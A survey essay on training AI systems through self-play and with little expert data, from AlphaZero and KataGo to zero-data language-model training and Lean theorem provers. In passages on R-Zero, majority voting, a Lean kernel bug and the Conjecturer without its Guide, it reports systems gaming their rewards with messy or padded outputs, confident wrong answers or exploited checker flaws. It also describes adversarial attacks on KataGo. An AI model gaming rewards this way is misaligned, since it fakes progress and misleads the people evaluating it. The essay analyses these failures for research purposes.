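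AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), had to learn this part too. It turned the board into an internal summary and learned to predict how a move would change the summary, which moves would then look good, and what result to expect. It played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and outperformed earlier systems on a collection of Atari video games. But it still practised on versions of each game that people had programmed to enforce the rules and report the score.

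For AlphaZero, people supplied the following:

- The complete rules, including a way to score any final position.
- A layout for the network's inputs and outputs that matched the board and the pieces' moves.
- A maximum game length, and an amount of random exploration that depended on the usual number of legal moves.
- The learning method, the network design, the code and the chips.

AlphaGo Zero's designers also built in the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go board produces an equivalent position. This work required experts in machine learning but not a strong Go player.

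### Fast gains, then slow ones

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, which rates below zero on DeepMind's scale, and passed a rating of 3,739 in 36 hours, gaining at least 2,500 points a day. A larger version finished 1,446 points higher after 40 days, which works out to fewer than 40 points a day after the first 36 hours. The comparison is rough because the two versions had different networks, but no plausible adjustment would turn the slowdown into a speedup.

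The chess results seem to show a similar slowdown. AlphaZero matched Stockfish after four hours of training. After nine hours, it scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, counting draws as half a point, a lead of only about 100 rating points. Chess exaggerates the slowdown, because perfect play probably leads to a draw and even a much better player can't win every game.

One cause is that as the network improves, the search overturns its first choice of move less often, so the network learns less from each game. The other is that AlphaGo Zero got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs, so people had to supply any better learning method or larger network.

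The open-source program KataGo, which learns in much the same way, has kept training for far longer. According to KataGo's site, volunteers' computers have played over 95 million training games since November 2020. By the site's estimate, doubling a computer's speed adds 150 to 250 rating points, so gaining another thousand would take a computer between 16 and about 100 times as fast. Many of KataGo's advances since 2022 came from people releasing new network designs, a better search and, in 2026, a network trained with a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's settings).

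A match in July 2026 gave some idea of how far ahead of people this had put KataGo. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap and beat KataGo by two games to one. The *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) valued the handicap at about 17 points of territory and reported that KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours a game. KataGo would surely have done better with more time. Still, this is a modest lead after a decade of superhuman Go, and there may be little room for a larger one. Players used to guess that a professional would need about three stones to beat a perfect opponent.

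### StarCraft and Diplomacy

DeepMind returned to human games for its next big project, AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a video game of war and economics. A player takes thousands of small actions before learning whether a plan worked. Random play almost never produces a sensible strategy, so a beginner that learns only from its own games has little to learn from. In 2019 Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind therefore started by training AlphaStar to imitate about 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players. After 44 days of practice in a league of AI opponents, it was above 99.8 percent. The team also used the human games during this practice to keep AlphaStar from drifting away from strategies that people play.

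Diplomacy is difficult in a different way because its seven players, who control the European powers before the First World War, need help from one another to do well. In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook's research laboratory trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game among agents that had learned from people.

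The number of players explains the difference. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and self-play tends towards it. With seven players there is no such guarantee. Agents that practise together may settle on their own signals for when to trust a neighbour, and these can be useless or even harmful at a table of people with other habits. A later Facebook agent, Diplodocus, practised against itself with a different goal:

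expected score − λ × (distance from predicted human play)

When λ is zero this is ordinary self-play, and when λ is very large the agent just imitates people. Two versions of Diplodocus that used values in between ranked first and third by rating in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. The rules of Diplomacy are enough to determine who won, but a program that has to work with people also needs data on how they behave, however good its verifier is.

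### The attacks on KataGo

Even in Go, self-play left a gap in KataGo's knowledge. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of the program. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs, so it can't have won by being good at Go.

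The attack lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late. Examining more positions helps only a little, since the attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions for every move. The trick also works against other leading Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

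KataGo's developer responded by starting some self-play games from hand-written examples of such rings. These games made up only 0.08 percent of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The examples were expert knowledge in the form of practice tasks, and training on them stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The other was a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual kind of network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness.

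| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 network) | 65% | 4,096 |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder, but all of them were still beaten. *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of this work, adds that the 65 percent in the first row drops to 27 percent when KataGo examines 65,536 positions. The new attacks were mostly variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to avoid from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause of these weaknesses. A program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never see the strange positions that a weak but cunning opponent would set up, and so never correct its mistakes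 about them. Its average strength can therefore rise far above the human level while it keeps specific weaknesses that an expert could quickly point out.

### The bitter lesson and the era of experience

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from results like AlphaGo Zero's in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes theirs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and Cyc is another strong example. He wanted researchers to give programs the ability to make discoveries, not the discoveries people had already made.

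The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had only moved into designing the networks. The kind used for images, for example, has a built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper as quickly, and thought a method that needs so much more data than a child does must be missing something.

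The Go programs support much of this. Two human decisions about AlphaGo Zero's network added about 1,200 rating points. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's many improvements made training several orders of magnitude more efficient. One of those improvements is a hand-made input that marks ladders, which AlphaGo Zero had been slow to learn. Sutton seems right that a program can eventually do without experts in its subject, but Brooks is right that this does not remove the need for experts in machine learning or make their ideas less valuable.

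In 2025 Sutton and David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that AI has so far learned mostly from human data, which limits it to roughly what people know, and that in the next era it will learn mainly from the results of its own actions. They propose rewards that come from the world instead of from human graders. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. Sutton (2025) presented the essay's argument in a public lecture, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*.

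Such rewards arrive much more slowly than the result of a game. If the assistant tests a diet on 10,000 volunteers for three months at a time, it gets 40,000 results a year. AlphaZero got that many from chess in about thirty seconds. The results are also noisy, and unlike a bad move in Go, bad medical advice or a mistake in traffic can harm people. The essay makes a good case that experience could take a system beyond human knowledge, but AlphaZero improved so quickly because it had a perfect simulator that took very little compute to run.

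Both men have since founded companies based on the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods of the game-playing programs. It is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to the Chinese financial site CFi (2026). *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will use Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

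Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build a much smaller machine, an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed called synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting itself against what actually happens. AlphaZero could stop learning when training ended and still play superbly because a simulated game of Go leaves nothing out, but hardly any other kind of expert work has a simulator that complete.

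## Language models trained without expert examples

Language models come closest to AlphaZero's situation in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero without showing it human solutions to the problems. Other researchers then had models make up the problems as well, and in 2026 they extended the approach to tasks that no program can grade, such as giving advice. They usually call these methods "zero data", but nearly all start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

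### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the return of examples

DeepSeek began with a base model, which is a model that has had only pretraining. Developers normally teach a base model to reason by having it imitate worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped this step. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers the model, all the rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the model's final answer was correct and whether its reasoning followed the required format.

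The training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, and each attempt's score is its reward minus this average, divided by the standard deviation, 0.43. The two correct attempts score about +1.7 and the six wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts slightly more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and there is no correct attempt to reinforce, so R1-Zero needed pretraining to get its first rewards. AlphaZero needed no pretraining because even a game between two random players has a result.

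DeepSeek reported that the model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. The model also began to write longer answers and check its own work. Nobody had rewarded it for checking, though its pretraining text must have included many examples of people checking their work.

"Zero" in the model's name refers only to the absence of worked solutions. People still supplied the problems, the correct answers and the pretraining text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For R1, its main release, DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and trained the model on them first. A later stage used about 800,000 samples, combining the best of the model's own solutions with material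 on other kinds of task. The final stage added rewards from a network that predicts which answers people prefer. The examples made R1 readable and useful for work such as writing, but R1-Zero had already learned to get far more mathematics problems right without them.

### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero could practise only on problems that people had collected. *LongZero* (2026) lists methods that remove the need for these problems by having the model propose the tasks it learns from. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes tasks and solves them. To propose a task, it writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. To solve one, it has to work out the program, the input or the output from the others. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, an input of 5 gives 11. The model might have to predict the 11, find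 an input that produces it, or write a program that fits this and several other input-output pairs. Running the code shows whether it succeeded.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if every attempt fails. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and zero for one that it always gets right. This pushes the proposer towards problems that are hard but possible, and the problems get harder as the solver improves.

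R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works without the code. Two copies of a base model act as challenger and solver. The challenger's questions have no known answers, so the solver attempts each one several times and its most common answer is treated as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when half the attempts match that answer, and it is reduced for near-duplicate questions. Half is a natural target because the solver learns most from comparing its attempts when successes and failures are evenly mixed.

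*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with others that use some human material. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Training | Human questions used | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
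|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 0, but a large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | about 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The two methods without human questions or documents improved the average by about 3 to 6 points. Some of this gain probably comes from how the researchers tested the base model. On grade-school mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues scored the smaller base model at 72.6 and its R-Zero version at 90.6, a gain of 18 points. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two systems on the same problems and reported 87.0 and 92.3, a gain of about 5 points. The two scores for the trained model are within 2 points of each other, while the two for the base model are more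 than 14 points apart. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to present the answer in the form the test expects, so part of what it learns from self-play may be how to present answers in that form.

### Learning from one's own consensus

The gains also end quickly. In tests by Chu and colleagues, R-Zero's scores peaked after two rounds and then fell. Each round consisted of a short period of training for the challenger and another for the solver.

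One cause is the majority vote. Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times, the correct answer of 15 three times, and other numbers twice. The training program rewards 12, the most common answer, so the next version of the solver gives it more often. The solver's answers agree more and its rewards rise, even though it is wrong more often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that rewarding a model for consistency at first worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but could later lead the model to favour confident wrong ones. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of the game decided who had won.

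Voting therefore helps only on questions where the model is already more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, measured this on programming problems. Voting among the model's attempts did well when the correct solution was the most common one, did much worse when it was the second most common, and could not find it when it ranked third or lower.

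The questions also deteriorate. Yu and colleagues measured how varied the wording of R-Zero's questions was, and the score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct pairs of words. The questions also became harder to answer, mostly because of their length, so the challenger earned its reward without producing better problems.

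Training new models on the output of old ones carries a related danger. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeating this over several generations causes "model collapse", in which rare kinds of content disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease. A sample of a thousand sentences has a 37 percent chance of not mentioning it at all, and a model trained only on that sample could not reproduce that information. Each generation loses more, and the lost material does not return. A verifier offers some protection by discarding mistakes, but it can't restore subjects that the model has stopped writing about.

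R-Few, a method proposed by Yu and colleagues, uses a little human data to prevent this. Before writing a question, the challenger receives zero to five examples from a small set of human questions. The solver trains on a mix of human and invented questions that are of medium difficulty for it. With this method, the questions stayed varied and steady in length. Using about 11,600 human questions, the larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, which had used twenty times as many, though the smaller model did not. Human questions from a given subject helped most in that subject, and mathematics questions helped across the widest range of subjects. A small amount of human data can therefore replace a large amount, but models of these sizes still did better with some human data than without any.

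### Tasks that no program can mark

Advice and essays have no correct answer for a majority to agree on. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the verifier with hints. A proposer writes a request and a short hint about how to answer it well. The generator, the model in training, first answers without the hint. The proposer's reward depends on how much less likely that same answer becomes once the generator has seen the hint:

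δ = average over the words of [log *p*(word without hint) − log *p*(word with hint)]

If the hint is useless, the probabilities stay the same and δ is zero. If the hint makes the generator half as likely to choose each word it used before, δ is about 0.69. The generator then writes a second answer with the hint and is trained to prefer it to the first. It should eventually write the better answer without a hint.

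This reward doesn't distinguish improvement from other changes, because a confident but misleading hint also makes the original answer less likely. Huang and colleagues prove a mathematical guarantee for a simplified version of the method, but it applies only if the hinted answers are usually better, and the method doesn't check this. The gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and from 42.77 to 43.90 for one of Meta's Llama models. The largest gain for Qwen3 was in contest mathematics, although over 70 percent of the training material was advice, writing and other tasks with no definite answer.

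J-Zero instead uses a third network, a judge that scores the solver's answers. A fixed judge limits progress because it gives the solver's answers the same score once they are all as good as it can recognise. Chu and colleagues therefore train the judge as well, on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the challenger's because only the solver has been trained to answer. In the other, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer should be better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

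To check these assumptions, Chu and colleagues had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. The solver beat the challenger 88 percent of the time at first and about 66 percent later. The combined answer won only 21 percent of the time in the first round, so most of those training pairs initially labeled the worse answer as the better one. It won more than half the time from the fourth round and 70 to 80 percent of the time later on. J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds. By then, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score had risen from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks.

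These are the best results among the zero-data methods, but they depend heavily on the judge's earlier training. The judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model trained on a large collection of preferences curated by people and AI together. When Chu and colleagues left it unchanged, the scores still reached 52.7 and 16.4, about four fifths of the full gain on checkable tasks and three fifths on open-ended ones. Training the judge further kept the scores improving after the third round.

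| Method | What it does without | What people or other models still supply, besides pretraining | How long the gains last |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Worked solutions | Problems with known answers | One long training run |
| Absolute Zero | Worked solutions, problems and answers | Software that runs code | Often levels off quickly |
| R-Zero | The same, and any outside check | Instructions for the challenger and a penalty for repetition | Two rounds |
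| G-Zero | The same, and any judge | A list of task types, and filters for bad answers | Two rounds |
| J-Zero | Worked solutions, problems and answers | A judge that has learned from preferences | At least ten rounds |

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning may only make a pretrained model succeed more often at problems it could already solve occasionally. Suppose a base model has a 20 percent chance of solving problem A on each attempt and a 2 percent chance of solving problem B. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does better. But with 200 attempts at each, the base model has a 98 percent chance of solving B at least once, so it will probably solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

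Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning reasoned in ways their base models already could. The range of problems they could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training methods gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of reasoning. On this evidence, a model that practises alone makes better use of what it already knows but needs a teacher to learn new methods.

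Other experiments support part of this. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) had programs similar to MuZero play board games against themselves. They converted the programs' searches into written explanations of the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply, then trained language models on these explanations. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. Board games contain no algebra, so the model must have improved mainly by making better use of mathematics it had already read.

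*Test-Time Self-Play* shows where such practice stops working. The system is given one hard programming problem and no feedback on whether its solutions are correct. A proposer creates related, easier problems by first writing a program and then a question that the program answers, so running the program gives the correct outputs. The solver practises on these and then tries the original problem. On problems that the untrained model sometimes solved, but less than 70 percent of the time, this practice raised the average success rate by 35 percentage points. On problems that the untrained model solved in 10 percent of attempts or fewer, the gain was about zero.

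*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that curriculum reinforcement learning, which arranges practice in a helpful order, can give a model abilities beyond those of its base model. Suppose a problem needs ten separate skills and the model manages each one 10 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so training on the problem directly would almost never produce a reward. If the model first practises each skill until it succeeds 90 percent of the time, it will solve the whole problem in about 35 percent of attempts. The base model could technically produce the solution too, but so rarely that no one would find it by sampling.

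The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability, since a base model already gives every possible text some tiny probability. The practical question is whether a model can design the right curriculum for itself. The 8-billion-parameter model that Yoshiyama and colleagues used could not do this for the hardest problems. Stronger models might, because they are better at identifying which easier problems lead to a difficult one.

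Some recent systems get around this limit by using outside information. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a proposer and solver with the same knowledge can't set each other problems beyond it, and tend to amplify their shared errors. In their system, a model of up to 30 billion parameters reads a document from a pretraining collection, then writes a complete practice environment as a program, with a hint for solving it. It is rewarded if the hint raises the score of the model practising there. The environment's code computes this score, so the hint has to help, whereas in G-Zero it only has to change the answer. The largest model scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight tests than with the best fixed set of environments, and giving documents to the model that writes the environments proved critical. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that use search tools, and attributes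 the weakness of earlier methods on general questions to a lack of varied data and tools. These systems don't need experts to write exercises, but they still rely on human writing as a source of new material to practise on.

### Pretraining on the output of programs

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) also removed the pretrained model. It began with two networks with random settings, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner tries to predict what they print, one byte at a time, just as a language model predicts the next word. Computers store text, images and sound as bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), so the learner can later try to predict real data in the same way.

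The programs run on a universal machine, which can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. It has a row of cells, each containing a number, and eight basic instructions. These move left or right along the row, add or subtract 1, start or end a loop, read a random byte, and print the current number. For example, the generator found this program:

+[.++]

The first plus sign changes the cell from 0 to 1. The program then repeats the instructions between the brackets until the cell returns to 0. Each time, it prints the number and adds 2, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even a generator with random settings produces some output.

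The hard part is deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues first thought of rewarding output that the learner finds difficult to predict, but the most difficult output is a stream of random bytes, which teaches nothing. They settled on a measure of learning progress:

reward = | *g* · Δ |

*g* is the change that training on the program's output would make to the learner's settings, and Δ is how much those settings have changed over the second half of training so far. Suppose the learner has only two settings. Between rounds 500 and 1,000, the first changed by 0.6, while the second moved back and forth and ended 0.01 from where it started. A program whose output would change the two settings by 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.30. Random bytes might change them by 0.02 and 0.9, which scores about 0.02. A sequence the learner has already mastered would change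 neither setting, so it scores zero. The real calculation also rescales each setting. The generator therefore scores highest with programs that extend what the learner has recently been able to learn.

By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues also drew 164 million programs at random, as many as the generator would write in more than 53,000 rounds, and found none that print any of these sequences. After training, the learner could learn simple tasks from examples without any change to its settings. It reversed strings almost perfectly. When adding two numbers, it began to get the last four binary digits right after about four examples and the first four after about eight.

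They then tested it on real data that neither network had trained on. The results below are for small learners with a million parameters, in bits per byte. A learner that guesses at random scores 8, and each one-bit drop in the score doubles the probability it gives the correct byte.

| Data | Self-play | Same system, rewards shuffled among programs | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
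| Program code in C | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |

A network that had never seen a word or a picture thus became much better than chance at predicting both. The shuffled column suggests that the rewards explain only part of this improvement. When the rewards went to the wrong programs, the system still kept about three quarters of its advantage over random programs on web text, but only about a third on photographs. Other parts of the system, such as editing and replaying old programs, must therefore account for much of the advantage on web text.

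A predictor that used only the frequency of each character in English would need roughly 4.5 bits per byte, fewer than this learner's 5.34. Larger learners did better, and their error fell along a steady curve as Cowsik and colleagues used more computing. For text, ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the error that self-play could still remove. That rate is similar to, or slightly faster than, what others have measured for training on real text, but self-play approaches a worse final score. Each further improvement of the same size also takes more computing than the last, so the curve shows no sign of acceleration.

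Self-play may be more useful as preparation for training on real data. A model that began with self-play needed 35 percent less real audio and 28 percent less image data to reach its final level than one that began with random settings. However, the gap between their scores had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the comparison does not count the resources used for self-play.

People still helped design the system. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several, added ten shortcuts to the machine's language based on patterns that human programmers often use, and tuned the training settings using scores on real text and DNA. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than one three-hundredth the size of the larger Qwen3 model. It is still unknown whether the method works at the scale of a useful language model.

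### Universal structure and contingent facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by separating two things that a model learns from ordinary text. Universal structure consists of patterns that turn up in many kinds of data. For example, something that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and an opening bracket usually has a closing one. Contingent information is particular to one world, such as the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru. They add the distinction to a standard formula for a model's prediction error:

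error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*c^β + *C*/*D*u^γ

*N* is the size of the model, *D*c is the amount of contingent information it has received, and *D*u is the amount of universal structure it has received. *E* is the error no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Training on real text increases both *D*c and *D*u. Self-play increases only *D*u, so the error from missing facts stays the same however long the programs run. Self-play can therefore improve steadily and still approach a worse final score than training on real text.

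Because the rates of improvement are similar, Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more real data. This may be less true of large models. A small network still has many general patterns to learn, but a large one probably learns most of them early in training and mainly learns facts after that. The shrinking advantage of the models that began with self-play also suggests this, since the other models soon learned much of the same structure from real data.

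The distinction also helps explain how far AlphaZero's result applies to other kinds of expertise. The rules of Go are contingent, because people could have chosen different ones, but they fit on a page, and computation can supply everything else a player needs. Mathematics with a proof checker is similar. A lawyer depends far more on contingent facts, such as what a statute says and how courts have interpreted it. Chemistry is in between, because a computer could in principle derive much of it from physics, but the calculations often take more resources than an experiment.

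Cowsik and colleagues write that "facts about a particular world must ultimately enter through interaction with that world." A system therefore cannot learn everything from computation, but it could gather these facts from its own experience instead of from experts, as Silver and Sutton propose. However, existing books and papers already contain the results of experiments that took people centuries.

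## Mathematics with proof checkers in place of expert graders

Mathematics depends on hardly any facts about the world, and a computer can check every step of a finished proof. It is the field where AI has gone furthest beyond what experts could label. In 2024 a system that practised with a proof checker matched the score of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were settling questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

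R1-Zero and similar models learned mostly from final answers, which a program can compare with the correct ones. Research problems in mathematics rarely have such answers. A proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, doesn't end in a number to compare, so another mathematician normally has to judge the argument. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally check every result.

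### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Here is a complete theorem, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩

Everything before the := sign is the statement that, for any two propositions *p* and *q*, if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. The assumption that both are true is named *h*. The proof comes after the sign. It uses the right half of *h* to establish *q*, and then the left half to establish *p*. If the two halves were in the other order, Lean would reject the proof, because there would be a proof of *p* where one of *q* is required.

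Long proofs work the same way but have many more steps. Users have to trust only a small part of Lean, the kernel, and they can export a proof and check it with a separate program, as Lean's creator points out in a talk (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). Lean can check a proof even if nobody understands it or has seen a similar one. A training program can therefore reward a proof of something no mathematician has proved, just as it can use the rules of Go to score a game between two programs.

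The checker can still have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a kernel bug of the kind that could let a false proof through. A system rewarded for every accepted proof would also be rewarded for exploiting such a bug.

### AlphaProof

People can also build a Lean proof one step at a time. Lean displays what remains to be proved, and the user chooses a step, such as splitting "*q* and *p*" into two smaller goals. De Moura says the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told him, "You have written my favorite computer game." Google DeepMind built AlphaProof by applying AlphaZero's method to this game, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

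The first difficulty was a shortage of statements to practise on, since most mathematics is written only in ordinary language. Gemini, Google's language model, was therefore used to translate about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Its first attempt at a translation was correct only about 60 percent of the time. But AlphaProof could still practise on mistranslated statements, because each is a definite claim that it can try to prove or disprove. For example, if "*n*² + *n* is always even" is mistranslated as "*n*² + *n* + 1 is always even", AlphaProof can disprove the mistranslation with *n* = 1, and Lean can check the disproof.

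AlphaProof's network suggests next steps in a proof and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search explores the most promising steps, as AlphaZero's search explores moves. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the steps that worked, and the improved network can then prove harder statements.

Unlike a game of Go, an attempted proof may end without any result to learn from. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof therefore generates a huge number of variants and practises on those first. For example, if the task were proving that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², an easy variant might be to prove that the first five add up to 25. Another might be to prove that (*n* + 1)² is larger than *n*² by 2*n* + 1, which is most of the idea needed for the full proof.

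AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with a geometry program, it solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold medal threshold, according to Google DeepMind (2024). People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

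No expert graded AlphaProof's practice proofs, but experts contributed a great deal before it began learning by trial and error. They wrote the original million problems, and the network first learned from mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. Many of those proofs come from Mathlib, a volunteer-built library with over a million lines of formal mathematics, by Lean's own description.

### Systems that set their own theorems

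AlphaProof learned to solve variants of problems, but the model that wrote the variants was not updated. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained both the solver and the model that writes the variants. It started with 5,000 problems, from school to undergraduate level, that a machine had translated into Lean. A language model then removed the problems that translation errors had made impossible to prove, leaving 3,323 targets.

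Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model had different jobs. The Solver tried to prove theorems. For each target that the Solver had not yet proved, the Conjecturer wrote a related but easier theorem. The Guide scored how relevant and how clearly stated this new theorem was. The Conjecturer's reward was:

(1 − Solver's success rate) × Guide's score

The reward was zero if the Solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30 percent. If the Solver proved a theorem in two of eight attempts and the Guide scored it 0.8, the reward was 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. A convoluted theorem with the same success rate and a Guide score of 0.1 received a reward of 0.075.

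When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer began to write theorems that were hard only because they were messy. More than 80 percent had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10 percent of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. R-Zero's questions had deteriorated in a similar way, but R-Zero had no outside check on its answers. Here every rewarded proof was correct, but the problem still occurred because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving.

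After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, which had practised on the same theorems for about 200 rounds. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets, which left 1,346 unproved. Self-play eventually proved almost 10 percent of those.

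Progress did not accelerate. The curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at 67.1 percent of the targets with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it, so on this projection even unlimited practice would leave about a third unproved. They expect that the Guide would also have to learn before it could help with the hardest problems. The researchers set the Guide's standards during a long trial run by reading the invented theorems, looking for flaws and rewriting its instructions to penalise them. These instructions are expert knowledge in the form of marking criteria, although one short set covered every theorem.

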